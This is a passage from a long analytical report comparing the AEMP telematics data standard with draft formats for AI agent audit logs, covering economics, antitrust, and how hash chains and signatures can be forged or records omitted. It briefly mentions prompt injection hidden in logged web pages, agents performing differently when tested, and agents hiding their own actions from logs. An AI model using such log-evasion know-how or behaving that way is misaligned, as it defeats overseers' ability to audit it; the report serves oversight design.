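Companies can supply quite different data to an owner who asks for it "in the AEMP format". Geotab, a telematics firm, has a plan called "John Deere AEMP" that brings John Deere machines into the same software as a customer's other vehicles. Geotab's *Data Set* lists eight kinds of data: location, engine hours, fuel level, total fuel used, idle time, distance, exhaust fluid level (on some equipment only) and fault codes.

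That list omits the other 11 elements of the standard, including payload, load count, caution codes and engine load factor. Gengelbach had singled out load factor in 2013, because a machine can be in use 80 percent of the time and average only a 20 percent load. A Deere owner who relies on Geotab's plan would not see it. Geotab's list does not show whether the readings are missing because Deere does not send them or because Geotab does not pass them on.

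Geotab and Trackunit also define one of the eight readings differently. Geotab gives total fuel used since the telematics device was installed, while Trackunit's schema gives total fuel used since manufacture. The two figures should nearly agree for a machine that left the factory with a device. But suppose an owner fits a device to an older machine at 3,000 hours, and the machine now has 5,000 hours and burns 15 litres an hour. It has used 75,000 litres in its life, but the device has counted only 30,000. Dividing the device's total by the hours on the meter gives 6 litres an hour instead of 15.

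How often the data is updated also varies. Geotab receives the Deere data once an hour, whereas Trackunit lets customers request data every 15 minutes. More frequent requests help only if the manufacturer has refreshed the data in the meantime. *The AEMP Standard*, a white paper from Proemion, a company that combines such feeds, says that a manufacturer may refresh its data every 20 minutes, every hour or whenever it likes, and that an owner who wants fresher data has to ask the manufacturer for it. Proemion suggests that weekly readings may be enough for planning services and hourly ones for refuelling, so an hourly feed is fine for most of the routine purposes the standard was meant for.

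Access to fault codes can depend on the customer's subscription. Geotab includes them in its Deere plan, but Trackunit provides them only with certain packages. A fleet that used Geotab for its Deere machines and Trackunit for the rest might get fault codes only for the Deere machines, depending on its Trackunit package.

Proemion describes the standard as widely adopted, but says compliance varies between manufacturers and even between models from the same manufacturer. A manufacturer may supply operating hours for some machines and not for others. Proemion has also seen hour counters go down, which should be impossible. If a fleet opens a service ticket at 450 hours for a service due at 500, a counter that then drops to 430 could close the ticket or open it twice. Proemion sells data cleaning, so it has a strong incentive to emphasize these faults. However, the faults it describes are specific,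 and the gaps between models are consistent with what Geotab states about its own Deere data.

### The translators

Firms that collect the feeds of several manufacturers and show them in one place are usually called integrators. Proemion, for example, fetches data from each manufacturer's servers, checks, corrects and stores them, and then shows them on its own website or sends them to the customer's software. The German firm syniotec builds the standard into two products, one for construction companies and one for rental companies. Manufacturers also offer such software, and Caterpillar's *Busted* advertises its VisionLink software for equipment of any make.

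Integrators seem to have become the main users of the standard, judging by Sutton's account and the number of such products, though nobody has published a count. This is because a contractor who fetches the data directly has to work around the gaps in every manufacturer's feed and edit the program whenever a manufacturer changes its login process, as Volvo CE did. An integrator makes the same edit once for all its customers. Crail's estimate of a day or two to set up a connection may well have been right, but it left out this upkeep.

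Trackunit's documentation also suggests that the company expects large users. An example reply runs to 993 pages, which at 100 machines a page would be more than 99,000 machines, though the example may come from a test account. A customer can fetch up to 50 such pages a second, a limit few contractors would ever notice.

This changes what Sutton's finding means, because an owner who looks at a syniotec dashboard is not "using the standard" in his sense, even though the standard may be why the dashboard exists or covers so many makes. According to syniotec, without a common format a company would need a special agreement with each manufacturer to get the data, and an integrator would have to develop software to handle the data. The standard removed part of that work. It is impossible to say how much of the saving reached contractors without prices from before and after, and most of the people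 who describe the benefit sell the dashboards.

In 2010 the AEMP wanted data to flow straight from each manufacturer into the owner's own fleet program, but owners ended up with another supplier to pay. SAE's *Increasing connectivity in construction* (2023) still described mixed fleets and proprietary telematics as obstacles to a single dashboard for a whole jobsite.

### The same outcome for agent logs

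If AI developers agreed on a common format for agent logs and it fared as the AEMP standard has, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would all announce support and export valid files. The files would nearly always include the agent's name, the times and the tool names. The rest would depend on the product and the subscription. One developer might include the full output of every tool call, another might include a snippet, and a third might provide the history only to customers on a business plan. When agents became able to do something new, each developer would record it in its own extension, and the common list of fields would stay as it was in the first year.

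Most deployers would pay a translator for a dashboard and never open the log files. Only organisations that run agents on a large scale, or on behalf of customers, would fetch the logs themselves. For everyday questions, such as which agents ran last week and how long they took, this arrangement would be a real improvement on decoding several undocumented layouts.

A shared agent log format modeled on this standard would serve an investigator less well. If the dashboard shows no output for a command that deleted a table, the harness may never have recorded it, the developer may have left it out of the export, or the translator may have dropped it. The owner of a Deere machine whose load factor is missing has the same problem but can inspect the machine. A deployer could protect itself by keeping the developer's original files alongside the translated ones and choosing translators that publish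 which data they pass on, as Geotab does.

A field in the schema could also help by giving the reason for each gap: not recorded, withheld, or not supported. Developers would have to agree to make that field compulsory in the first version, because rules like JCMA's would make it hard to add the requirement later.

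## Why rival manufacturers agreed, and whether AI developers have the same reasons

Caterpillar, the world's largest maker of construction equipment, helped write a format that made it easier to run Komatsu machines alongside its own. Yet in the usual economic theory of compatibility, the market leader is the firm most likely to refuse to make its products work with those of its rivals.

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, studied products that become more valuable to each buyer as more people buy them. The effect is direct for telephones and indirect for computers, whose owners benefit because people write more software for popular models. The effect is also indirect for construction machines, because software firms are more likely to write a program that reads Volvo's data if many people own Volvos. With a common format, the same program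 serves the owners of every make.

### Why a market leader may refuse

In Katz and Shapiro's model, the price a firm can charge is *A* + *v*(*y*) − *z*. *A* is a base level of demand, *v*(*y*) is the extra amount buyers will pay for a network of *y* customers, and *z* is the number of units all firms sell in total. Production costs are zero and each firm's sales equal its price in equilibrium, so its profit is the square of its sales.

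Suppose *A* is 11, and a network is worth 7 to each buyer when it has 4 customers, 13 when it has 10, and 16 when it has 18. With separate formats, a large firm can sell 10 units at a price of 11 + 13 − 14 = 10, while a small one sells 4 units at 11 + 7 − 14 = 4. With a common format, the two firms' customers form one network of 18, and each firm sells 9 units at 11 + 16 − 18 = 9.

| | Separate formats | Common format |
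|---|---|---|
| Large firm's profit | 100 | 81 |
| Small firm's profit | 16 | 81 |
| Both firms together | 116 | 162 |
| Buyers' gain (*z*²/2) | 98 | 162 |

The firms end up equal because their products differ only in the size of their networks. Real excavators differ in many other ways, so a real market leader would lose less.

If adopting the format costs each firm 5, the small firm gains 60 and the large firm loses 24. Together they would be better off by 36, but a joint standard needs both of them, so the large firm vetoes it. The small firm could win the large firm's agreement by paying it between 24 and 60, perhaps as a licence fee.

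A firm loses its veto if its rival can build an adapter alone. In the 1960s Honeywell wrote a program that let its mainframes run software made for IBM's. The small firm in the example would pay for an adapter like this, and the large firm's profit would fall to 81 whether or not it consented. Katz and Shapiro note that the large firm might then spend money to block the adapter, for instance in court.

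### Why firms wait for each other

Firms that would all gain from a common format can still fail to adopt it. Suppose building a data feed costs 2. If two manufacturers, A and B, both build one, software firms write programs for the format and each manufacturer gains 5. If only one builds it, hardly anyone writes a program and that manufacturer gains 1. The table gives A's net result first, then B's.

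| | B builds | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | 3, 3 | −1, 0 |
| A waits | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Neither regrets its choice if both build or both wait. If A thinks B will build with probability *p*, A's expected payoff from building is 3*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 1/4.

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985 that firms can get stuck like this when each is unsure what the other wants. Talking beforehand helps if their interests coincide. In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), they added that those who switch early bear a disproportionate share of the costs during the changeover. That may help explain the lag that Nick Redd of Caterpillar expected in 2015 before enough manufacturers supported the standard.

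Fierce competition can make the delay worse. In a model by the economist Rysman, firms in a very competitive market may avoid a standard their rivals use, even when it would bring them many customers, because they would rather differ from those rivals.

### What the manufacturers gave up

The manufacturers had little to lose in 2010. They shared five readings, and a rival's engineer can learn almost nothing about an excavator's design from how many hours it has run. Contractors choose an excavator mainly for its price, how well it digs and how quickly the dealer can fix it, so Caterpillar was unlikely to lose many sales by reporting hours in a common format. Each manufacturer kept the temperatures, pressures and fault histories on its own site, so customers still had a reason to go there.

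The people asking for the format bought from several manufacturers, so a contractor with a mixed fleet could count a manufacturer's refusal against it when placing the next order. The AEMP represented these buyers as a group, but it also had manufacturers as associate members. Government Fleet's *Off-Road Telematics Data Standard In Development* (2014) counted more than two dozen of them. The manufacturers' own association, the AEM, which had 938 member companies, also joined the project, so neither side had to accept a text written by the other. ISO later provided a forum that belonged to neither side.

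The committee also reduced the waiting problem by setting one starting date for everyone. Each manufacturer knew that its rivals were testing the same code for the same date, so it must have thought them more likely to deliver.

The manufacturers may have had a more defensive motive. One alternative Pat Crail described in 2010 was to replace every factory device in a fleet with an outside firm's system. That would have hurt every manufacturer, because the outside firm would have held the data and dealt with the customer. A common feed made the factory devices more useful in a mixed fleet and the outside system less attractive. None of the manufacturers published its reasoning, so it is hard to know how much this motive mattered.

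### Checking who follows the format

When a standard is optional, a manufacturer can easily get credit for announcing support while delivering only part of the data. The associations anticipated this, and in 2014 they planned a certification programme that would cover fleets and software firms as well as manufacturers, according to Global Highways' *Industry agrees telematics data deal* (2017).

The AEM planned a test database so that software developers could try out their programs without contacting each manufacturer, according to RER, a magazine for equipment rental companies. The AEMP planned to check feeds from other telematics providers as well as from manufacturers.

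It is unclear whether either service ever opened. Rental managers were still complaining in 2022 that manufacturers supplied different versions of the standard, so if the AEMP did check feeds, the checks had little effect. A manufacturer that failed a check would have lost at most some goodwill.

Agent logs would be much easier to test than excavator data. To check an hour meter properly, a tester has to run the machine for a known time. To check an agent log, a tester can replace the model with a script that always requests the same twelve tool calls, then make one call fail and another return 10,000 lines. The exported log passes if it contains all twelve calls in order, marks the failure, and either keeps the long output or marks where it was cut. This test would catch missing output that a schema check would not, and repeating it after every release would take almost no effort.

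### Customers who can leave

Some customers of AI developers have the same problem as the contractors, but it is unclear how many large companies run agents from several developers at scale. No association of companies that deploy agents seems to have taken up log formats the way the AEMP took up telematics.

Part of the reason may be that these customers have less need to organise. A contractor keeps an excavator for years, while a software team that dislikes its agent can try another the same day. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI also save their session files on the user's disk, so anyone can write an adapter, as the continues and casr projects did. The developers don't have the veto that Katz and Shapiro describe over these files.

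A developer could regain the veto by encrypting the files or moving sessions to its own servers, and it already has the veto for agents that run there. The law also matters because, as Katz and Shapiro point out, strict patents and copyright make compatibility depend on joint agreement, while looser protection leaves room for adapters.

The theory also predicts that smaller AI developers will favour a common format and the leader will resist it. A deployer that has built its monitoring around one developer's logs has to rebuild it to switch, which helps the developer with the most customers. But it is hard to predict which developer that will be next year. The leading coding tools of 2024 had several serious competitors by early 2026. A leader that might soon be one of the smaller firms has less reason to veto the format today.

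### What a log gives away

An agent log can reveal far more about an AI product than engine hours reveal about a machine. A complete log may contain the developer's standing instructions to the model, the descriptions of its tools, and the model's reasoning. A competitor could copy the instructions, or collect thousands of logs and train its own model to work the same way.

OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* compares two ways for agent software to produce logs in the OpenTelemetry format. A developer can build the logging code into its product or rely on a separate library that outsiders help maintain. One listed advantage of building it in is that the developer can keep new features secret until release.

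However, the parts an investigator needs most may not be secret. When an agent deletes a table of customer data, the command and its output concern the deployer's own database, and the deployer could have watched both on screen. If these were shared in a common format, a competitor could learn something about how the agent works, but much less than from its reasoning or standing instructions. Developers could therefore repeat the manufacturers' bargain with a larger shared part that includes tool calls and their results, and leave the reasoning to each developer's own extension.

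This would still be a loss for an investigator who wants to know why the agent deleted the table. It also assumes that developers would agree to share that much, when they might prefer to share only times and tool names, the closest thing an agent has to an hour meter.

### Too many places to agree

The manufacturers had one obvious place to negotiate. AI developers have at least three, with different aims.

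OpenTelemetry, the open standard for software logs, is the furthest along. Its group on generative AI is writing common names for what agents do. The stated aim is to avoid tying customers to the format of one vendor or framework (a toolkit for building agents). The group based its first draft for agents on a Google white paper. Frameworks may add their own conventions to the common ones, much as Trackunit adds readings to the telematics standard. A firm such as Traceloop can write an outside library for somebody else's framework, which makes the library an adapter in Katz and Shapiro's sense. The group mainly wants to help companies monitor and debug their software, so an investigator's needs come second.

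The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols, received a request in May 2026 for a session on whether to form a working group on agent auditing. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, argued that existing logs and permission systems each capture one part of what an agent does, and that nobody can reliably connect these parts across several companies' systems to find out who started an action and under whose authority. The group would have written a common model for audit records and a way to pass the information needed from one service to the next. The proponents were Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson, Pam Dingle of Microsoft and Henk Birkholz. The request lists Birkholz's draft on agent conversation records as a possible solution. None of the three proponents came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whereas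 Caterpillar, Deere, Volvo and Komatsu all helped to write the 2010 telematics standard.

The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on July 6. The document's public history doesn't include a reason, but overlap with other work is a plausible explanation. In the IETF's *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), a mailing-list thread from May, Thomas Fossati saw "quite a lot of overlap" with existing groups. The request lists six areas of overlap, including OAuth, the login method that the telematics standard uses.

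The IETF was open to discussing AI agents. At its meeting in Vienna later that month, three of the five exploratory sessions on possible new work dealt with them (IETF, 2026). One covered the protocols that agents use to communicate with tools and with each other. *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* records strong support for the IETF as the venue and support for a working group, but participants did not support the proposed scope and split on what the group should produce.

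The third place is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out a programme in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), the second post in a NIST series on identity, followed in October. Identity matters for logs because a record of a deleted table is of limited use if it doesn't show which agent deleted the table and for whom.

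Logging itself seems to come later. In May NIST held a workshop on incidents involving advanced AI, with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November, lists areas for future work, including monitoring, evidence collection and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users. NIST could bring the developers together, as the AEMP did with the manufacturers, but its initiative leaves the lead to industry.

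Having several forums makes the waiting problem worse. In the example above, a firm builds only if it thinks there is more than a 25 percent chance that its rival will build to the same format. Suppose it sees a 60 percent chance that the rival will adopt a format, but three formats are equally likely. The chance of a match is then 20 percent, so the firm waits. One established format, even a mediocre one, would give it a better reason to start.

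### What antitrust law allows

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, regardless of any claimed benefits. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which means weighing the effects on competition. *Cooperative Standard Setting* explains that courts and agencies usually apply the rule of reason to joint standards, unless the standard amounts to a "naked restraint of trade". *Laws, Cases and Regulations* quotes a federal appeals court that in 1988 called setting and monitoring trade standards a "legitimate and beneficial function" of trade associations.

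Congress gave standards organisations additional antitrust protection in 2004. The United States Code's *Rule of reason standard* (2024) prevents courts from treating their standards work as illegal per se. To qualify, an organisation needs open and balanced procedures, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. The definition excludes the companies that take part. An organisation can also limit its damages by notifying the government in advance, but this does not change the participating companies' liability. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google misused a standards group, the group might have more protection than the companies.

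The classic example of misuse involves electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. In 1980 a private fire-safety association was about to vote on whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit. The largest maker of steel conduit and its allies packed the annual meeting with new members recruited only to vote against plastic, and they won. The plastic manufacturer sued. The steel company argued before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) that it was immune from antitrust liability, as it would have been for lobbying a legislature. The Court disagreed, even though the company had technically followed the association's rules. It reasoned that the benefits of a private standard depend on safeguards against members with an interest in restraining competition.

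The equivalent for agent logs would be large developers voting to require a field that only their own harnesses can fill, which would shut out a small open-source rival. Agreeing on field names and units carries much less risk. Agreeing on what to withhold would be more dangerous, because a joint decision not to export reasoning, for example, would limit what customers could get from any of the developers. Agreeing on a price for access to the logs would be worse still. The AEMP standard avoided that problem by letting each provider decide what to charge. Katz and Shapiro were similarly wary of payments between firms that adopt a standard, because a fee on every unit sold can reduce everyone's output as a cartel would.

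Companies have less guidance on collaborating with competitors than they used to. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on the subject at the end of the previous administration and did not replace them. In February 2026 they asked the public what new guidance should cover, and the FTC mentioned information and data sharing as a possible topic. A law firm's alert, *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, added standard-setting by trade associations. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked specifically for guidance on collaboration over AI safety and security. Developers who don't want to wait can ask either agency to review a particular plan in advance. The antitrust risk of writing a log format in an open forum looks manageable, and not a good reason to do nothing.

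### Customers or legislators

Those who expect customers to bring about a shared format can point to construction, where nobody forced the manufacturers to agree. AI developers' customers start from an even easier position, because they can write adapters for many of the logs without asking the developers. Large customers can also put a format into their contracts, and a bank that spends millions on agents could refuse to buy any that do not export their tool calls. Liebowitz and Margolis, who think economists have exaggerated the problems of networks, argue that ordinary ownership and contracts can solve many of them.

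But customers will ask for what they need, and most need to know what their agents cost, how long they took and whether they finished their tasks. They can get all of this without seeing any command output.

The case for legislation is that some benefits go to people outside the bargain. Suppose that adopting the common format in the first example cost each firm 30 instead of 5. The firms' joint profits before that cost would rise by 46, less than the 60 they would spend, so they would refuse even if they could pay each other. Yet buyers would gain 64, bringing the total benefit to 110, which exceeds the cost. Katz and Shapiro warned against drawing policy conclusions from such a simple model, but it leaves out everyone except the firms and their buyers. When an agent damages a third party's system, the victim may need the log more than the deployer does.

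The deployer may prefer that no full log exists. A contractor benefits from an accurate record of a machine's operating hours because it shows when to change the oil. But a company whose agent has broken into someone else's server may see a detailed log as evidence that could be used against it, so it will not press its supplier for a better one.

Customers could therefore plausibly bring about a common format for times, tool names and costs, most likely through OpenTelemetry. Developers will probably keep a complete record of commands and results only if the law requires it, or at least if an insurer or a very large customer insists on it. If a law required the record without naming a format, investigators would have full logs in three different layouts, which would be much easier to fix than missing logs.

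## What the draft formats for AI agent logs specify

Several groups are already writing formats that AI developers could adopt. OpenTelemetry is standardizing the names for what agent software reports while it runs. Three IETF drafts describe a full record of an agent's session, a chain of linked records, and a way to connect records that different companies keep. ISO and the European standards bodies are working on logging for AI systems in general.

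The formats differ most in whether and how they record the text of a command. Suppose again that an agent deletes a table of customer data, this time with the database command `DROP TABLE customers`. Depending on the format, an investigator might find the command itself, a fingerprint of it, or only a note that a tool ran for one second.

### OpenTelemetry's traces and spans

OpenTelemetry's records of running software consist of spans. A span describes one operation, with a name, a start time, an end time and a list of attributes. It can also point to the span that started it, and all the spans of one job form a trace. A trace of the deletion would look roughly like this:

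```text
invoke_agent data-cleaner     07:29:40 to 07:30:09
    chat                      07:29:41 to 07:29:58
    execute_tool              07:30:00 to 07:30:01
    chat                      07:30:02 to 07:30:08
```

Somebody gave the agent a job, the model asked for a tool, the harness ran the tool, and the model read the result and replied. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the invoke_agent span. It also defines create_agent, for setting up an agent, usually on a remote service. Each attribute has a requirement level:

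| Level | Main attributes of an invoke_agent span |
|---|---|
| Required | The operation, and the provider of the model |
| Required if available or applicable | The agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation's identifier, the model requested, the type of any error |
| Recommended | The model that answered, the token counts, the reason the model stopped |
| Opt-in | The chat history sent to the model |

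Software that never has access to the agent's name can omit it and still comply with the second level. That leaves two attributes that every span must have, and one of them, the provider's name, can be wrong. Many companies' models accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the monitoring software may not know whose model is answering. The conventions require only the software's best knowledge of the provider, and they suggest checking the model name and server address to find out more. The value "openai" could therefore be valid on a span for another company's model, much as Trackunit can put a device's serial number in the field meant for the machine's serial number.

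Tokens, like fuel, can be counted twice by mistake. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and developers usually charge by them. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the input count should include tokens that the provider read from a cache. If a request has 100 input tokens and 50 of them came from the cache, the span should record 100 input tokens and 50 cached tokens. A dashboard that adds the two would report 150.

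The same page makes recording opt-in for the text of messages, the model's standing instructions and the descriptions of its tools. It warns that messages are likely to contain personal data. The chat history also includes tool calls, such as the page's example of a call to `get_weather` with the argument "Paris", followed by the result, "rainy, 57°F". An organisation that leaves content recording off would not record the chat history in which `DROP TABLE customers` appears. The trace would still show that the agent ran a tool at 07:30:00 and that the tool finished a second later.

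Companies often keep only a sample of their traces to save storage, and the conventions list the attributes that software should set at the start of a span to help it choose which traces to keep. If a company kept one trace in a hundred, the record of the deletion would probably be lost. A company can set its software to keep every trace with an error, but that rule wouldn't catch the deletion, because the tool did exactly what the agent asked.

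None of this is a flaw in a format for monitoring, which needs durations and token counts more than customers' messages.

In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's two pages on these conventions carried the status "Development", as did nearly every attribute on them. The exceptions were the error type and the server's address and port, which OpenTelemetry also uses for other kinds of software. These exceptions may be why descriptions of the conventions disagree about whether they are stable.

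OpenTelemetry's names can still change. Software that follows version 1.36.0 or earlier should keep using the old names by default, but whoever runs the agent can switch to the newest ones with a setting. A company with several agents may therefore receive old names from one and new names from another. Under ISO's telematics standard, the program that requests the data chooses the version instead.

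### A record of the whole session

Verifiable Agent Conversation Records, a format by Birkholz and colleagues, is meant to preserve a session so that an organisation can show afterwards what its agent did, whichever developer built the agent. Their slides for the IETF describe the problem as "Agent says it did X. Did it really?" They also hope that comparable records will help people notice agents that perform differently when they are being tested.

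They posted the first version in February 2026 and the second on August 31. A record must have a schema version, an identifier and a session. The session must have its own identifier, the name of the model and its provider, and a list of entries. Birkholz and colleagues define five types of entry:

| Entry | Required, besides the type | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Nothing (the type says whether it came from the user or the assistant) | Content, time, identifier, parent message, model, token counts |
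| Tool call | The tool's name and its input | Time, identifier, call identifier |
| Tool result | The output | Time, identifier, call identifier, status, error flag |
| Reasoning | The content, which may be empty | Time, identifier, encrypted content, subject |
| System event | The kind of event | Time, identifier, details |

The deletion would produce an entry like this one:

```json
{
  "type": "tool-call",
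  "name": "Bash",
  "input": { "command": "psql -c 'DROP TABLE customers'" },
  "call-id": "c17",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-30T07:30:00Z"
}
```

Here the investigator can read the command. The entry with the tool's output would carry the same call identifier, c17. Messages have a separate link, the parent identifier, because a conversation can branch when a user goes back and asks for something different. An entry can also contain other entries, because some developers nest entries in their own files.

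The schema requires little. The paper's review of eleven laws, standards and guidelines found that most require precise times, but its schema would accept a record with no times. It would also accept a session with no entries, since the list may be empty. Such a session would be similar to Trackunit's reply with a header for each machine and no readings.

The schema keeps each tool call's input in the tool's own layout. One agent might change files with a tool named Edit and another with apply_patch, and the schema accepts both sets of arguments as they are. A program could count tool calls across developers, but it would need separate code to work out which file each call changed. The draft has an optional part for this, which lists each file, the lines that changed, and whether a human, an AI or both wrote them. A manager could use it to look up which agents changed a certain file last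 week. However, according to a note in the August version, nobody has yet validated this part against real session data.

The rules for reasoning are less strict. A developer that wants to keep its model's reasoning secret can leave the readable content empty and supply an encrypted copy. The record then shows that the model reasoned at that point, but an investigator can read the reasoning only if the developer cooperates. Rival developers might accept a similar arrangement, in which they share tool calls and keep reasoning private.

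Developers can add their own fields at almost every level. This makes the format easier to adopt, but it also creates the extension problem that telematics customers have with Trackunit. Agent logs also pose a security risk that records of engine hours do not. An agent's log may contain a web page in which somebody planted instructions for AI models. If an investigator asks another model to summarise the log, that model may follow the instructions. The draft warns about this risk and tells software not to assume that unfamiliar fields are safe.

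The February version also had a mistake about units. Birkholz and colleagues allowed times as seconds since the start of 1970 in one place and as milliseconds in another. The number 1,780,000,000 is a day in late May 2026 if it counts seconds, but a program that expects milliseconds would read it as January 21, 1970. The August version gives milliseconds in both places.

### What standing the drafts have

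All three IETF drafts in this section are individual drafts, which anyone can post. The IETF hosts them on its website but has not endorsed them, and no IETF working group has adopted them. Each draft lasts at most six months unless a new version replaces it, and each carries a warning against citing it as anything other than work in progress. The February version of the conversation format expired on August 29, two days before its replacement appeared.

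The August version credits contributors from NVIDIA, Ericsson, Amazon Web Services, Strolid and Huawei. It names nobody from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, although its list of known file formats includes those of Claude, Codex and Gemini.

IETF's *References to draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* lists one proposal by other people, vCon Agent Session, that depends on the draft. vCon is a format for recorded conversations such as phone calls. According to slides at the IETF, putting an agent's record inside a vCon would add ready-made ways to note who took part, record their consent, and remove a single entry that contains personal data. The proposal shows interest in the format, but anyone can write a draft that depends on another draft.

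### Signing a record

To sign a record, software computes a value from the record and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the value. The check fails if the record has changed since it was signed, a property called tamper evidence.

Birkholz and colleagues put the record in an envelope with four parts: a protected header, an unprotected header, the record and the signature. The signature covers the protected header and the record. The unprotected header holds a summary, including the session's identifier, the developer's name, and the start and end times. Software can use the summary to sort through thousands of records without opening each one.

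The signature doesn't cover the summary, so somebody could change the developer's name or the start time there without invalidating the signature. Software that relies on the summary to find all the sessions from one afternoon could then miss one whose start time was changed. It should at least compare each summary with the signed record inside, although this loses some of the convenience of using the summary.

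The summary also identifies the record's format, and the known values include the developers' own formats. It therefore appears that a deployer could sign Claude Code's original session file and translate it later. This would be good practice, because an error in the translation could not damage the evidence. The common format has an optional field for the name and version of the program that made the record, which would help an investigator trace an error to a particular translator.

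### Twelve fields in every record

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a much stricter format. Raza Sharif, of the firm CyberSecAI, posted the first version in March and the second on August 19. Every record must have twelve fields:

- identifiers for the record, the agent, the session and the preceding record
- the agent's version number and the time
- the type of action, its details and its outcome
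- a trust level from L0 to L4, which reflects how far somebody has verified the agent's identity
- the hash of the preceding record
- the phase, meaning whether the recorder wrote the record before, during or after the action

There are seven types of action: tool call, tool response, decision, delegation, escalation, error, and lifecycle, which covers events such as the start of a session. Optional fields include the model's name, the cost, details of any human override, and a signature.

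The phase is the newest required field. Sharif's March version had eleven required fields, and people who built software on it pointed out that a record that an agent was "denied" permission proves little if the software could have written it after the action. The August version requires software to record a denial before the action. For AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, it also requires a record before any action that changes an outside system, so an agent about to delete a table would leave a record even if everything crashed a moment later.

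Software can check that the phase field is present, but not that it is correct. The draft's worked example follows a £500 payment through six records. The second record describes a call to a sanctions-screening service and has the phase "pre_execution", which means the recorder should have written it before the call. But the same record gives the call's duration as 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known in advance, and none of the checks listed in the draft would catch this contradiction.

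The strictest rule concerns content. Records must not contain raw inputs or outputs, only their hashes. A hash function turns any text into a value of fixed length. The one Sharif uses, SHA-256, produces 64 characters, and changing a single letter of the text gives a completely different result. The main details of the deletion would look like this:

```json
{
  "action_type": "tool_call",
  "action_detail": {
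    "tool_name": "Bash",
    "parameters_hash": "(64 characters)"
  },
  "outcome": "success"
}
```

An investigator cannot read `DROP TABLE customers` from the hash. Someone who suspects that command can hash it and compare the two hashes, but an extra space or semicolon in the original would produce a different hash.

Hashes also protect the privacy of short text poorly, because anyone can hash every likely value until one matches. Sharif writes that nobody can recover the original data from a content hash, which is reasonable for long, unpredictable text. In the payment example, the hash of the payment's parameters begins with d4735e3a265e16ee, as does the SHA-256 hash of the single character "2". That value is presumably a placeholder, but if the parameter were a six-digit customer number, a laptop could try all million possible values in seconds.

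Sharif expects organisations that need the raw data to keep it in a separate system, linked by the record's identifier. The Agent Audit Trail then acts as a seal for a log stored elsewhere, and that log still needs its own format.

Sharif estimates that hashing and signing a record to seal it would take only about two milliseconds. An agent that produces 10,000 records a day would need between 3.6 and 7.2 gigabytes to store a year of records, before compression.

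### How a chain of records exposes a change

Each record contains the hash of the one before it. Here is a chain of three records, with made-up four-character hashes and the command in plain text to make it easier to follow. The last column is not part of the log but is computed by whoever checks it.

| Record | Content | Stored hash of the preceding record | Computed hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
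| 1 | Session starts | none | 3f9a |
| 2 | Tool call: `DROP TABLE customers` | 3f9a | b27c |
| 3 | Session ends | b27c | 60d1 |

Suppose somebody changes record 2 to `SELECT * FROM customers`, which only reads the table. The hash of record 2 is now, say, 81e0, but record 3 still contains the old hash, b27c, so the checker reports a break at record 3.

A more careful forger would also replace b27c with 81e0 in record 3. Every link would then match and the check would pass. With three records this takes one extra edit, and with 3,000 a short program could do it. The chain only helps if somebody keeps a later hash where the forger can't reach it. Here, editing record 3 changes its hash from 60d1, so a copy of 60d1 at another organisation would expose the forgery.

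In Sharif's draft, the closing record of a session contains a hash computed from all the links. The draft recommends storing a copy in a separate system that accepts new entries but no changes, preferably under somebody else's control. It does not require this, so a deployer that keeps everything on one server can still produce valid chains.

A chain is weakest at its end, because if somebody deletes the last of three records, the first two still form a valid chain. The draft recommends a closing record for every session but accepts that agents sometimes crash without writing one, so a log whose last hour was deleted could look like the log of an agent that crashed.

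Lawful deletion also creates a way to tamper with the log. When a person has the right to have their data erased, the draft replaces the record with a "tombstone", which keeps the original's hash and gives the reason for the deletion. The next link no longer matches the replaced record, so checking software has to accept the old hash without verifying it. Anyone who can edit the log could therefore hide an awkward record and give privacy as the reason. A reader would at least see that a record had been there.

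### What a signature cannot prove

Signatures close some of these gaps, because a forger without the private key could not sign the altered records. But in Sharif's scheme the agent normally signs with its own key, and the deployer usually controls the agent. The signature therefore protects the deployer from a storage company that alters its logs, but gives much less protection to a victim who suspects the deployer.

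Birkholz and colleagues write that a valid signature shows that the holder of the key produced the record but "does not guarantee the truthfulness of its contents". Changes made before signing leave no trace, and the draft specifies signing only when the conversation ends or at set checkpoints. In an eight-hour session without checkpoints, every entry could therefore be open to alteration until the end.

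Timestamps are no better protected, since the signer supplies them and could backdate them. A thief who obtains the key can forge records that look genuine, and a signer can disown a genuine record by claiming that a thief made it. The usual remedy for disputes about timing is an outside service that confirms when a record existed. Sharif puts the delay at 50 to 200 milliseconds for each request to such a service, so software would probably send records in batches.

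Omission is the hardest problem. If the harness never records the deletion, the log contains only "session starts" and "session ends", but its hashes still match and its signature is genuine. A signature alone therefore cannot achieve the first of Birkholz and colleagues' seven goals, which is to assure readers that a record matches the conversation that took place.

For agents with a verified identity, Sharif recommends that a separate recorder, such as a gateway that every request passes through, write the log instead of the agent. Sharif argues that this recorder has no incentive to leave anything out. That addresses the risk that an agent hides its own actions, but the deployer usually owns the gateway and can have many reasons to remove a record.

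### Records from every party

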